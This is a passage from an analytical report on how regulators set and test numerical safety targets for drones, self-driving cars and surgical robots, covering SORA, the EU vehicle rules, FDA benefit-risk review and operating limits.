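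The classes also match the target only roughly, because they go up by factors of ten. A one-metre drone flying above an area with 500 people per square kilometre is in class 4. Where there is little air traffic, it needs SAIL III, which allows one loss of control per 1,000 hours. An average crash would hit 0.00325 people, so if every hit kills, there would be about three deaths per million hours, three times the target. Cautious assumptions elsewhere may offset this. For example, the standard crash area is that of a gliding fixed-wing drone, which sweeps more ground than a quadcopter falling steeply, and the class is based on the most crowded stretch of the route.

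The steps can also be too strict. The drone in the worked example has a crash area of 100 square metres, so it belongs in the 650 column. Over an area with 1,000 people per square kilometre, it falls in class 7 and SAIL VI, where it is allowed to lose control no more than once in a million hours. The direct calculation allowed ten times as many crashes. JARUS lets operators submit their own calculation if they think the grid is too strict for their drone.

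### The dispute over EASA's thresholds

In July 2024 EASA proposed reliability thresholds for drones at SAIL V and VI. They apply to each "catastrophic failure condition", meaning a failure that EASA expects to kill at least one person. Each such failure may occur at most once in 10 million flight hours at SAIL V and once in 100 million at SAIL VI. Twelve commenters submitted 106 comments on the proposal, and several asked where the numbers came from.

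Michel Allouche, an independent expert who helped write SORA 2.5, called them "quite arbitrary". UAV DACH, a drone association, asked why EASA needed such strict limits when the overall target was only one death per million hours. The defence company Thales pointed out that the SAIL VI figure matched the one for crewed aeroplanes of more than 6,000 pounds (about 2.7 tonnes), while the drones in question weigh no more than 600 kg. A commenter from Safran, an aerospace manufacturer, thought the jump from SAIL IV was too steep to achieve.

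EASA replied by deriving its targets from how often an operator may lose control of a drone, which at SAIL V is once in 100,000 hours. EASA assumes that technical failures cause 10% of these losses, so they may cause one loss per million hours. It also assumes that a drone has ten possible catastrophic failures, so each may occur once in ten million hours. The same steps give once in 100 million hours at SAIL VI.

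Allouche had already guessed this derivation and shown how much the limit depends on the two assumptions. If technical failures caused all losses of control, the SAIL V limit for each failure would be one per million hours. If they caused 10% but there were 100 possible catastrophic failures, it would be one per 100 million hours. Nobody had the accident data to choose between these sets of assumptions.

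EASA largely conceded the point about data. It took the figure of ten failures from light crewed aircraft, and it acknowledged that technical faults may cause a larger share of accidents in highly automated drones, because the crew has less to do. It argued that the two errors should offset each other, since a more complex drone would have both a larger share of technical accidents and more ways to fail. This is plausible. For example, if technical faults caused 50% of accidents and there were 50 possible failures, the limit would again be one in ten million. But the true share and number of failures are unknown, and EASA promised to review its figures once there is more experience in service.

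Allouche, Thales and the firm Anzen each suggested limiting the combined rate of all catastrophic failures, so that nobody would have to guess how many there are. EASA refused because an applicant could not show compliance until the end of the project, when engineers had analysed every system, and because the rules for dealing with faults found later treat each failure separately. These are fair practical reasons, but with a separate limit for each failure, a drone with 40 possible catastrophic failures, each exactly at the limit, would lose control through technical faults four times as often as EASA's derivation assumes.

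EASA had a better answer to the complaint that it treated drones more harshly than crewed aircraft. Rules for crewed aircraft mainly protect the people on board, while rules for drones protect people who have nothing to do with the flight and, in EASA's view, expect more safety than passengers do. Starr's distinction between chosen and imposed risk is therefore still a reason for stricter engineering in a current regulation. EASA kept its thresholds and relaxed only the development standards for less serious failures.

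The thresholds follow from a published target by simple arithmetic, so "arbitrary" is too strong a word for them. But their precision is misleading, because either assumption could be wrong by a factor of ten.

### The EU's figure for self-driving cars

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU. In a footnote, the European Commission suggests that manufacturers "could" consider an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one per ten million hours, when they bring such a vehicle to market. The Commission based the figure on current accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU, but the footnote does not include the calculation. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services.

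This target is ten times lower than the drone target, but the two are not directly comparable. The drone figure excludes everyone involved in the flight, while the car figure counts all deaths, including passengers. Cars also spend nearly all their time close to people.

Americans had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, or 2.7 per ten million hours at an average of 25 miles an hour. The EU's figure is little more than a third of that. But it still reflects an average driver more than a careful one, because it comes from accident data that presumably include drunk and distracted drivers. The regulation as adopted in 2022 defines unreasonable risk by comparison with "a manually driven vehicle", and the definition does not mention a competent and careful driver.

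Because the figure is a total, it doesn't show who dies, and it leaves out injuries. Combining buses with cars is also a problem, because a driverless bus that only matched the combined average would be less safe than the ordinary buses people use now.

Setting the limit per hour also allows slower vehicles to cause more deaths per mile. A shuttle that averages 10 miles an hour can cause seven times as many deaths per mile as a car that averages 70 and still meet the same limit. An operator could improve its hourly figure by driving more slowly, although passengers would spend longer on the road for the same journey. A limit on deaths hardly matters for cars that park themselves, because at parking speeds an injury is more likely than a death. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports that the Commission lifted the cap on the number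 of these vehicles in March 2026.

### How long it takes to prove a target

Statisticians have a shortcut, the "rule of three", for judging what a spotless record proves. Suppose a machine kills at a steady rate of r deaths per hour, and each death is independent of the others. The chance of no deaths in T hours is then

P(no deaths) = e^(−rT).

If the true rate were r or worse, a long run without a death would be unlikely. To have 95% confidence that the rate is below r, the tester needs a run so long that a machine with rate r would have had at most a 5% chance of completing it. Setting e^(−rT) to 0.05 gives rT = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, and so

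T = 3 / r.

The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) applies this directly to drones, letting a designer show reliability by flying without a failure for 30 hours at SAIL I, 300 at SAIL II, 3,000 at SAIL III and 30,000 at SAIL IV. These figures, from the CAA's *GM1 Article 11 Annex E. Functional test based (FTB) methodology*, are each three times the permitted interval between losses of control. After 3,000 hours in service without losing control, an operator permitted to fly over 500 people per square kilometre at SAIL II may also move up to SAIL III and fly over 5,000 people per square kilometre.

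The flight hours count only if they represent the real operation, including flights at the drone's limits. After any loss of control, the designer must find the cause. If the fix changes the design, the designer may have to repeat some or all of the flying. The UK CAA also warns that flight hours are a poor way to judge software, which needs other analysis. It does not consider the method feasible above SAIL V.

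Under the rule, the EU's figure for cars requires 30 million hours of driving without a death. A thousand cars driving ten hours a day would take just over eight years to reach that total. If one person died during that time, the requirement would rise to about 47 million hours.

The test would also fail many safe cars. A car that exactly meets the target has a 5% chance of getting through 30 million hours without a death, and one that is twice as safe has only a 22% chance. Even a car ten times safer than the target would fail about a quarter of the time. A regulator that required 30 million hours without a death before approval would therefore reject many cars that meet the target.

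Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a company would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that automated cars kill no more often than American drivers. Driving that far would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, running day and night at 25 miles an hour. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. They concluded that test driving alone cannot establish safety before cars go on sale.

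The arithmetic still holds, but fleets have grown. By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, close to Kalra and Paddock's lowest figure. They drove those miles in public service, after the authorities had allowed them on the road. At 25 miles an hour, the total comes to about 11 million hours, a little over a third of what the EU's figure would require even if nobody had died.

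Assuming a steady rate is also a problem, because developers change their software often. A strict regulator would restart the count with each release, while a lenient one would credit the new software with miles an older version drove. The sensible course lies between these and depends on what changed, which an engineer has to judge from the design.

### Estimating risk with less driving

One way to estimate the rate of rare deaths is to count a more common event and multiply by how often it leads to a death. SORA does this with losses of control. For cars, the natural choice is injury crashes, which happen so much more often than deaths that a fleet can measure their rate within months.

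However, a multiplier taken from human drivers may be wrong for a machine. In the areas where Waymo operates, nearly 6% of human drivers' injury crashes cause a serious injury or death, compared with less than 2% of Waymo's. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's injury crashes would have overestimated its serious crashes more than threefold. The same ratio could underestimate serious crashes for a car that had few minor bumps but sometimes failed to brake at high speed.

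Developers can also learn from near misses. A common measure is time to collision, the number of seconds two road users have before they hit each other if neither changes speed. A fleet records thousands of encounters, and analysts fit a curve to the closest ones and extend it to zero, where a collision happens. This method uses much more of the data than a crash count does. It works for dangers that build up gradually, such as following too closely, but it would miss the danger from a car that never detects a certain kind of obstacle, because that car might have no close calls before it hits one.

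The third method is simulation that concentrates on dangerous situations. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van once in 100,000 hours of driving, and a simulated car kills the child in one run out of 1,000. This situation contributes one death per 100 million hours, which is a tenth of the EU's limit. A developer can estimate this from several thousand runs instead of hundreds of millions of hours on the road. To estimate the total risk, the developer must repeat this for every situation that matters and know how often each occurs. The estimate leaves out any danger that nobody thought of. The simulated car must also behave like the real one, and the European Commission requires an assessment of how credible a manufacturer's virtual tests are.

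Each of the three methods relies on a different assumption to make up for the lack of data on deaths. If injury rates, near misses and simulation all put a car's risk well below a target, a regulator has better grounds for confidence than any one of them would provide, as long as they don't all miss the same risk.

### Britain's case against a number

The UK government refused to set a numerical risk target for self-driving cars, partly because British fleets will be small at first. This is a good reason not to set a target for deaths, because a fleet of 500 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would need 16 years without a death to support the EU's figure.

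It is much less convincing for injuries. Suppose ministers set a limit of one injury crash per million miles, a figure invented for illustration. The same 500 cars, at 25 miles an hour, would cover about 46 million miles in a year. A fleet exactly at the limit would have about 46 injury crashes in that time, and a fleet twice as safe would have about 23. The chance of a fleet at the limit having 23 or fewer is less than one in a thousand, so a year would be enough to tell the two apart.

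The objection about small fleets also applies to the annual report ministers must make under the Automated Vehicles Act. A fleet too small to test against a numerical risk target is also too small for crash data to show that it is as safe as careful drivers. Officials can judge how the vehicles behave in the meantime, but Parliament also asked for safer roads, and checking that will eventually require counting crashes.

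Britain uses numerical risk targets for drones. The UK CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment* adapts SORA 2.5, and the CAA doesn't require three million flight hours without a death before it approves a route. Engineers can use the target to work out how reliable a drone has to be, even before anyone can test whether the drone meets it. Working this out is harder for a car. The harm from a falling drone depends mostly on its size and speed and on how many people are below. A car is among people all the time, and whether a mistake kills somebody depends on what everyone nearby does next.

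Ministers can also make the stronger argument that Britain's baseline is harder to measure than the EU's. The EU could take its figure from ordinary accident data because its definition refers to manually driven vehicles in general. Britain's baseline is the careful and competent driver, so any British figure would depend on a guess about how many miles such drivers cover. Parliament could still pick a round figure and defend it as a political judgement, as ministers once did for the industrial plants at Canvey Island.

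## Weighing benefit against risk in surgical robots

A benefit-risk determination is a regulator's judgement that a device's probable benefits for a stated use outweigh its probable risks. The FDA makes these determinations for the riskiest medical devices and for new kinds of device. Unlike the careful-driver standard for cars and the target for drone deaths, they take into account the device's benefit to the patient. The FDA may therefore approve an implant that kills one patient in 100 and reject a less beneficial one that kills one in 10,000.

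This is easier to defend in medicine than on the road, because the patient who takes the risk usually also gets the benefit.

### What the FDA weighs

The FDA's *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval* (2019) guides manufacturers and the agency's reviewers. Reviewers look at the type and size of a device's benefits, how many patients get them and how long they last. They assess harms in much the same way. Benefits and risks generally count only if scientific evidence supports them. Reviewers then consider how certain the evidence is, how severe the disease is, what other treatments exist, whether training or warnings could reduce the harm, and what risks patients would accept.

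The FDA and vehicle regulators both use the phrase "unreasonable risk", but the FDA's meaning is much more permissive. In the guide, a risk is unreasonable only if no group of reasonable patients would accept it for the probable benefit.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an implant for people with a severe chronic condition who have tried everything else. About 75% of them benefit substantially, and 1% die from the surgery. The chance of other harmful events after the operation is below 3%, as is the chance of a later problem such as a fracture of the device. The trial followed patients for only a year, so nobody knows how long the benefit lasts. The FDA writes that it would probably approve the implant, partly because most patients were willing to take the risk.

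The FDA has no formula for this, but simple arithmetic shows what the decision implies. Let B be the value of relief to a patient and D the loss from dying. Ignoring the lesser harms, the implant is worth having if

0.75 × B > 0.01 × D, or B / D > 1/75.

The implant therefore makes sense for anyone who would accept a 1-in-75 chance of death in return for certain relief. Suppose, with invented figures, that another treatment helped 70% of the same patients and killed one in 1,000. Out of 1,000 patients, the implant would help 50 more than the other treatment and kill nine more. The implant would then be the better choice only for people who would accept an 18% chance of death in return for certain relief. Few people would now want it, even though it is no more dangerous than before.

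For this reason a benefit-risk determination can go out of date. The FDA acknowledges that it may weigh benefits and risks differently as new therapies arrive. It also tolerates more uncertainty about novel devices that meet an unmet need, partly because later versions may be better. RAND's researchers made a similar case for putting imperfect self-driving cars on the road early. The weakness of both arguments is that the first users bear risks for the sake of later ones.

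### ISO 14971 and the European duty

Manufacturers weigh benefit against risk before a regulator gets involved. Most follow ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. The manufacturer lists the hazards, estimates the risk from each and compares it with limits it sets itself, since the standard gives no numerical limits. If a risk is too high, the manufacturer should first try to design it away, then add guards or alarms, and rely on warnings and training last. If the risk is still over the limit and further reduction isn't practicable, the manufacturer may weigh it against the medical benefit. It must also judge all the remaining risks together and keep collecting information after sales begin.

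EU law is stricter. Annex I of Regulation 2017/745 requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the benefit-risk ratio. Suppose a robot's arm stops whenever it meets resistance. Making the arm more sensitive would prevent some injuries, but past a certain point it would interrupt so many operations that patients would be worse off, and the manufacturer should not increase the sensitivity further. Unlike Britain's ALARP rule, the EU wording for devices makes no allowance for cost, so only a loss to patients can justify not reducing a risk further.

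### Why the FDA never weighed most surgical robots

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely determines what a manufacturer has to prove. Heather Agler, deputy director of the FDA office for surgical devices, outlined the routes to market in her August presentation *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (2026).

| Class | Risk | Usual route | What the manufacturer has to show |
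|---|---|---|---|
| I | Low | Mostly no review before sale | Compliance with general rules, for example on labelling |
| II | Moderate | 510(k) | Substantial equivalence to a device already on the market |
| I or II, with no earlier equivalent | Low to moderate | De Novo | Benefits that outweigh the risks, given suitable controls |
| III | High | Premarket approval (PMA) | Safety and effectiveness, usually with clinical trials |

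Under the 510(k) route, a new device must be substantially equivalent to an older one, its "predicate". It must have the same intended use. If its technology differs, it must also be at least as safe and effective as the predicate and raise no different questions of safety. Like the careful-driver standard for self-driving cars, this test is a comparison, but with another machine rather than a person. The FDA's guide to weighing benefit and risk covers PMA and De Novo applications but, as the National Law Review points out, not 510(k) submissions.

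The FDA cleared the first surgical robot, AESOP, through the 510(k) route in 1993, as a Class II device. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, identified 49 robots and found that 44 had come through 510(k) and five through De Novo. Only 19 of the 49 had clinical data in their applications. For most surgical robots, then, the FDA assessed whether the machine was as good as an earlier one, without deciding afresh whether its benefits justified its risks.

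There is a reasonable case for this. A manufacturer that improves the grip of a familiar instrument shouldn't have to run a trial with hundreds of patients, and the cost of PMA could shut out smaller companies and specialties with few patients. But small changes add up, a problem known as predicate creep. As an invented example, suppose each new robot injures 5% more patients than its predicate, a difference too small for laboratory tests to detect. After ten such clearances, the injury rate would be 63% higher. Lee and colleagues note that other researchers have identified predicate creep in surgical robotics.

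### How much the robots do on their own

Lee and colleagues found the 49 robots by screening 37,981 records in FDA databases, covering clearances from 2015 to 2023. They graded each robot on a five-level scale of autonomy. As with the SAE levels for cars, a higher level means the machine does more of the work.

| Level | What the robot does | Robots | With clinical data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves only under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 (86%) | 13 |
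| 2 | Carries out preprogrammed actions for a specific task | 4 (8%) | 3 |
| 3 | Plans part of the operation for the individual patient and carries it out under supervision | 3 (6%) | 3 |
| 4 | Makes decisions and operates with little human involvement | 0 | – |
| 5 | Operates with no human involvement | 0 | – |

The da Vinci robot is at Level 1 because its arms only reproduce the surgeon's hand movements. TSolution One, at Level 3, plans how to cut a patient's bone for a new hip or knee and then mills it while the surgeon watches. The other two Level 3 robots take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles for transplants. A mistake with a hair follicle is less serious than one with a hip, and Lee and colleagues accept that their levels don't measure risk, which depends on the procedure.

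All three Level 3 robots had clinical data, compared with under a third of those at Level 1, which is somewhat reassuring. But all three reached the market through 510(k), and only seven robots were at Levels 2 and 3, too few to show that the difference reflects a policy.

The FDA had authorised more than 50 robotic systems by the time of a December 2026 workshop, according to *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. That total may use a different definition of a robot than the count of 49, so subtracting one from the other wouldn't reliably give the number added since 2023.

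Researchers also disagree about where each level begins. *Surgery 4.0*, a 2026 paper, places laser eye surgery at Level 4, along with bone-milling robots, because the milling machine removes the tissue itself once the surgeon has approved the plan. Lee and colleagues studied only Class II devices, so their count could not have included the eye lasers, which need PMA in the United States. The disagreement over bone milling, however, is about definitions. Regulators would have to settle it before requiring PMA for every Level 4 robot, because such a rule would give manufacturers good reason to describe their machines as Level 3.

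### The risks that autonomy adds

At present the surgeon is the main safeguard. The Level 2 and 3 robots on the market require the surgeon to review the plan or decide which automatic actions to allow. Agler listed several ways in which autonomy could weaken this safeguard:

- The machine may act on an error before anyone can stop it.
- Clinicians may defer to the machine even when it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias.
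- A surgeon with less to do may lose track of the state of the patient or the device, and so be slower to step in.
- The machine may fail to adapt to unusual anatomy or a sudden change in the patient.

Automation bias and inattention are human failures, and they probably get worse as the machine improves, since a surgeon who has watched 500 flawless operations has little reason to expect trouble in the next. A manufacturer therefore has to test the surgeon and robot together rather than assume that the surgeon's skill simply adds to the robot's reliability. Agler recommended studies of how people use the device, along with laboratory, animal and clinical tests. She also listed benefits, including more consistent work, less fatigue and access to procedures in places without a specialist.

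Agler warned manufacturers that a Class II device may need PMA once they add autonomy to it. If the FDA acts on this, adding autonomy could end the chain of equivalence to earlier devices, and reviewers would have to weigh a surgical robot's benefits against its risks from the beginning. But the FDA does not treat all autonomy this way. Agler's examples include Moon Surgical's Maestro, which has a 510(k) number even though it uses machine learning to recognise surgical instruments and moves the camera to follow them. Aiming a camera badly is less serious than aiming a blade badly, because a surgeon can correct the camera but the blade may do permanent damage.

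### What injury reports can and cannot show

Hospitals and manufacturers must report suspected device problems to the FDA, which publishes the reports in its MAUDE database. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) covers 10,624 reports about robotic surgery from 2000 to 2013, when American surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic procedures. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. In 1,557 cases, burnt or broken pieces of an instrument fell into the patient, and in 1,078 an instrument malfunctioned in operation, for example by moving without a command or failing to work. A 2026 review, *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, still describes this as the most comprehensive data on the subject.

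Deaths and injuries stayed fairly steady from 2007, at about 83 per 100,000 procedures. The death rate was 52 per 100,000 in heart, chest, head and neck surgery and 5.7 in gynaecology, urology and general surgery. This ninefold difference is a good reason for the FDA to judge a device for a stated use, though it probably has more to do with the difficulty of the operations and surgeons' experience with the robot than with the machine.

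The reports also make it hard to tell how much the machine contributed to the harm. Of the 86 deaths that Alemzadeh and colleagues reviewed, the reporters attributed half to the inherent risks of surgery and 7% to mistakes by the surgical team, and they gave no usable cause for 31%. Device malfunctions featured in 62% of the 410 injuries the researchers reviewed.

Many problems are never reported to MAUDE. Malfunction rates published by individual hospitals averaged 3% of procedures, more than six times the rate in MAUDE. Changes in reporting can also look like changes in safety. Reports of all kinds rose from an average of 550 per 100,000 procedures in 2004–2011 to about 1,000 in 2013, after the manufacturer changed its reporting practices and the press took an interest.

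Even complete reports wouldn't be enough for a benefit-risk determination, because they don't record benefits. Alemzadeh and colleagues also caution that the data cannot show whether robotic surgery has more complications than other surgery. A hospital that replaced open operations with robotic ones might see hundreds of malfunctions and still have healthier patients. MAUDE is useful for finding faults that an engineer can fix, such as insulation that burns through.

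### The cervical cancer trial

Researchers can make this comparison with a randomised trial, but not with injury reports. *Minimally Invasive versus Abdominal Radical Hysterectomy for Cervical Cancer* (Ramirez, Frumovitz et al., 2018) reports the LACC trial, which assigned 631 women with early cervical cancer to open surgery or to minimally invasive surgery through small incisions. Surgeons had widely adopted the minimally invasive operation because patients lose less blood and go home sooner.

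Four and a half years after minimally invasive surgery, 86.0% of the women were alive without a recurrence, compared with 96.5% after open surgery. Three-year survival was also lower, at 93.8% compared with 99.0%, or 52 more deaths per 1,000 women.

Only 15.6% of the minimally invasive operations, about 45, were robotic, and the rest were conventional keyhole surgery. The trial is therefore strong evidence against the minimally invasive approach but provides little evidence on whether using a robot makes it better or worse. Melamed, Margul and colleagues partly filled this gap in *Survival after Minimally Invasive Radical Hysterectomy for Early-Stage Cervical Cancer* (2018), an analysis of American cancer records in which about 80% of the minimally invasive operations were robotic. Four-year mortality was 9.1% after minimally invasive surgery and 5.3% after open surgery. This evidence is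 weaker because the women were not randomly assigned, but it also favors open surgery.

In February 2019 the FDA warned patients and surgeons that nobody had established the safety and effectiveness of robotic devices for preventing or treating cancer. Its reviews had generally compared complications in the first 30 days after surgery, and it had never authorised a robot specifically for cancer treatment. Surgeons still used the robots for cancer, which American doctors may do once a device is on the market. The FDA said it would expect evidence on recurrence and survival over much longer periods before authorising that use.

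At 30 days, the minimally invasive operation looked like an improvement. Its main harm, recurrence, appeared years later, and few doctors would think to report it as a device problem. Neither the 510(k) comparison nor the MAUDE database was likely to reveal this harm. Reviewers making a full benefit-risk determination would also have missed it if they had counted only short-term outcomes.

### A robot that operates on its own

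*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a robot worked on eight gallbladders from dead pigs without a surgeon's intervention and succeeded every time. The robot had not trained on any of them.

The system runs on a da Vinci robot and uses two AI models. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, the first examines camera images every three seconds and gives an instruction in words, such as to place a clip on the left tube. The second turns the instruction into about two seconds of movement. The team trained both models on about 17 hours of recordings of people operating on 34 other gallbladders. In some recordings, the operator deliberately put the robot in a bad position and then recovered, to teach the models to correct mistakes. The models needed this ability because the robot sometimes missed its grasp or moved too far.

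The robot performed only the 17 clipping and cutting steps of a gallbladder removal, and people loaded the clips and changed the tools. A Johns Hopkins University researcher was therefore too generous in calling the result "really a full procedure", as quoted by ZME Science. In a preliminary comparison, the robot was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon. It was also working on dead tissue, which doesn't bleed or move with the patient's breathing. Bleeding can hide the tubes the robot has to find.

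Eight successes are also weak evidence of reliability. A robot that failed in 31% of operations would still have a 5% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. The *SRT-H* (2025) team points out on its website that the chance of failure grows with the number of steps. If each of 17 steps worked 99.9% of the time, about 1.7% of operations would fail. Americans have around 700,000 gallbladder removals a year, so at that rate a robot that did them all would fail nearly 12,000 times.

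Some failures are harmless because the robot can try again, but cutting a bile duct can't be undone. Surgeons injure the main duct in a few of every 1,000 operations. By the rule of three, it would take about 1,000 operations without such an injury to show with 95% confidence that the robot's rate is below three in 1,000.

Axel Krieger, one of the researchers, told Medical Design Briefs that the team will next test the robot on live animals, then apply to run a first study in humans. The developers would then have to choose a route to market. They could hardly claim equivalence to an ordinary da Vinci, because there the surgeon, not software, identifies the right tube. They could use De Novo only if the FDA considered the risk moderate and controllable. PMA seems more likely, and Lee and colleagues report speculation that Level 4 and 5 robots will fall into Class III. They also raise the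 possibility that such a robot would be practising medicine, which is largely a matter for medical societies rather than the FDA.

The FDA is still working out what evidence to ask for. In September 2026 it issued a 50-page draft guidance on surgical robots that covers instrument control, software, clinical data and training, among other topics (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). Industry and patient groups have asked the agency to clarify when it wants animal tests and how it will judge simulations, according to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*. The December workshop dealt specifically with the benefits and risks of autonomous and remotely operated robots. In a separate discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices, the FDA proposes testing a device's competence on benchmarks and then confirming it in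 clinical use, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*. A similar approach might suit SRT-H, whose planner issues instructions in ordinary language.

The developers would also have to show a benefit to patients, and the experiment provides little evidence of one. The robot moved more smoothly than the surgeon, but smooth movement matters only if patients recover better. Savings for the hospital don't count as a health benefit. In a city hospital, the alternative is a competent surgeon and a low risk of serious harm, so even a small extra danger would be hard to justify. On a ship or a remote military base, the alternative may be no operation, so the FDA could reasonably approve the same robot for use there even with a considerably higher rate of injury.

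## Operating limits as a condition of approval

Operating limits are the conditions within which a machine may act on its own. For example, a regulator could approve a surgical robot for ships but not for city hospitals. Vehicle, aviation and medical regulators all set operating limits so that a machine can do useful work in some places years before it is safe everywhere.

Operating limits can reduce risk substantially because some conditions are much more dangerous than others. Suppose a robotaxi fleet has 0.5 injury crashes per million miles on dry roads and 3 per million in rain, and drives a tenth of its miles in rain. Its overall rate is 0.75 per million. If the regulator forbids driving in rain, the rate falls by a third and customers lose only a tenth of the service.

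The three fields differ in who keeps the machine within its limits and in what happens when it leaves them.

| | Self-driving car | Drone | Surgical robot (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the limit | Operational design domain | Operational volume | Indications for use |
| Who proposes it | Manufacturer | Operator | Manufacturer |
| Who keeps the machine within it | The car's software | The crew and automatic systems | The surgeon, who may lawfully go beyond it |
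| What happens at the edge | The car stops or a human takes over | The crew recovers the drone or ends the flight | Nothing |

### The operational design domain

SAE International, the standards body behind the levels of driving automation, defines the operational design domain (ODD) as the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires the manufacturer to set measurable boundaries for the ODD. The car must recognise conditions that include rain, snow, fog, light, time of day, road markings, road type, number of lanes and geographical area. An inspector can check whether a car stayed within a measurable boundary, such as visibility of at least 150 metres, which would not be possible with a vague one such as "good weather".

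A domain can also cover who is in the car and what equipment surrounds it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) covers automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself between a drop-off point and a parking space. The car may not exceed 30 km/h, and the manufacturer must set a lower maximum where the car park requires it. If the domain excludes passengers, the system must work only when no person or animal is inside the car. The car may rely on markers or sensors in the building, provided they remain available and secure.

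Because the domain is so narrow, the Commission could set a stricter safety requirement. A self-parking car must avoid every collision with anyone or anything in its path, while the general rules for automated vehicles accept that some collisions are unavoidable because a person or car appears too suddenly. The stricter rule is realistic because a car travelling at 30 km/h can stop in under nine metres with moderate braking of 4 metres per second squared.

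### What a car does at the edge

A car that reaches the edge of its domain needs a fallback, which in a Level 3 car is the driver. Under UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, the system prompts the driver to take over and normally waits at least ten seconds before it starts to stop the car itself. A Level 4 car can't rely on a driver, so it carries out a "minimal risk manoeuvre" that ends in a "minimal risk condition", usually a standstill somewhere out of the way.

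The valet parking rules show how detailed operating limits can get. The car must immediately enter the minimal risk condition if it detects damage or misuse. If it seems to have left its domain only because its positioning was briefly inaccurate, it may continue once it confirms that it is still inside. After a stop, a person can switch the car to manual and drive it away.

A self-driving car's fallback, whether stopping or moving out of the way, can itself cause harm. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. The robotaxi's software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car pulled over to clear the lane, dragging her about six metres.

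Fallbacks can also fail when many cars need them at once. If a power cut put out a city's traffic lights, every car in a fleet could be outside its operating domain within a minute. One stopped car is a nuisance, but several hundred could block ambulances. A regulator who tests one car at a time would miss this problem.

### Drones that leave their permitted area

SORA, the method that drone operators use to assess a planned flight, contains a fuller account of what happens when a machine leaves its limits. JARUS divides the space around a flight into layers:

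- The flight geography is where the drone flies normally.
- The contingency volume surrounds it. A drone that enters this volume is in an abnormal situation, and the crew must bring it back. Together with the flight geography it makes up the operational volume.
- The ground risk buffer is a strip of land around the operational volume, where the drone should come down if it gets out.
- The adjacent area lies beyond the buffer, where the drone might crash if it flew away altogether.

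The crew should start emergency procedures as soon as the drone reaches the edge of the operational volume. These may include ending the flight deliberately, so that the drone falls in the buffer rather than on a town.

The adjacent area extends as far as the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum of 5 km and a maximum of 35 km. For a drone with a top speed of 30 metres per second, that is 5.4 km. SORA uses the average population density of this area, because a drone that flies away could go in any direction. For the operational volume and buffer, it uses the density of the most crowded part.

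Containment is SORA's term for the measures that keep a drone from flying away, and the operator may need a low, medium or high level of it. The level depends on the drone's size, the people nearby and the reliability already required of the operation, which SORA expresses as a SAIL from I to VI. For example, a three-metre drone flying within a kilometre of an outdoor crowd of 40,000 to 400,000 people needs high containment at SAIL I or II, medium at SAIL III and low at SAIL IV. The required level falls as the SAIL rises because a more reliable operation loses control less often. If the crowd is larger than 400,000, SORA does not allow the flight below SAIL IV.

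JARUS tells authorities to watch for operators who try to exploit these boundaries by including land they don't intend to fly over, just to change the make-up of the adjacent area.

The layers provide a margin between where a drone should be and where it becomes dangerous. A car has no equivalent strip of empty ground. When rain gets too heavy for the car to handle, it is still on the same road among the same people, and its only margin is the time it has to react.

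### Indications for use and off-label use

The FDA authorises a medical device for its indications for use, which state the condition it treats and the patients it is meant for. The manufacturer may promote it only for those uses. This limit does not bind surgeons, who may also use the device for other purposes, or "off-label". The main American law on medical devices lets doctors use any legally marketed device for any condition, within a legitimate relationship with the patient.

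There are good reasons to let doctors use a device in ways its label doesn't cover. The surgeon has examined the patient, needs the patient's consent and can face a negligence claim. Some patients have conditions so rare that no manufacturer would pay for a trial, and they would lose treatment if doctors had to keep to the label.

The FDA weighs benefit against risk for a stated use, but nobody has to do the same for an off-label use. This matters little when one surgeon tries a new use on one patient, but much more when thousands of surgeons adopt it, as they did with robotic and other minimally invasive surgery for cervical cancer years before the LACC trial revealed the harm.

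Written limits such as indications also restrict use less when the machine is more general. A surgeon could hardly use TSolution One, the bone-milling robot, on a gallbladder, but can use the da Vinci robot almost anywhere in the body.

The case for letting surgeons use a robot off-label depends on their judgement, so it weakens as the robot makes more of the decisions. A surgeon's experience is of limited help if the software was never trained or tested on the organ being operated on. For a robot that chooses where to cut, the FDA would have good reason to ask the manufacturer to restrict the software to the authorised operations, much as a self-driving car's software prevents it from driving itself outside its operating domain.

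### Limits on the number of machines

Limits on operating conditions lower the risk per hour or per mile. A regulator can also limit how many machines operate, which lowers the total harm if that risk estimate is wrong.

In 2022, the EU capped registrations of fully automated vehicles at 1,500 a year for each vehicle type. Suppose 1,500 of these cars each drive ten hours a day and cause one death per million hours of driving, ten times the EU's indicative limit. They would kill five or six people in the first year. A fleet of 100,000 equally dangerous cars would kill 365 in the same time.

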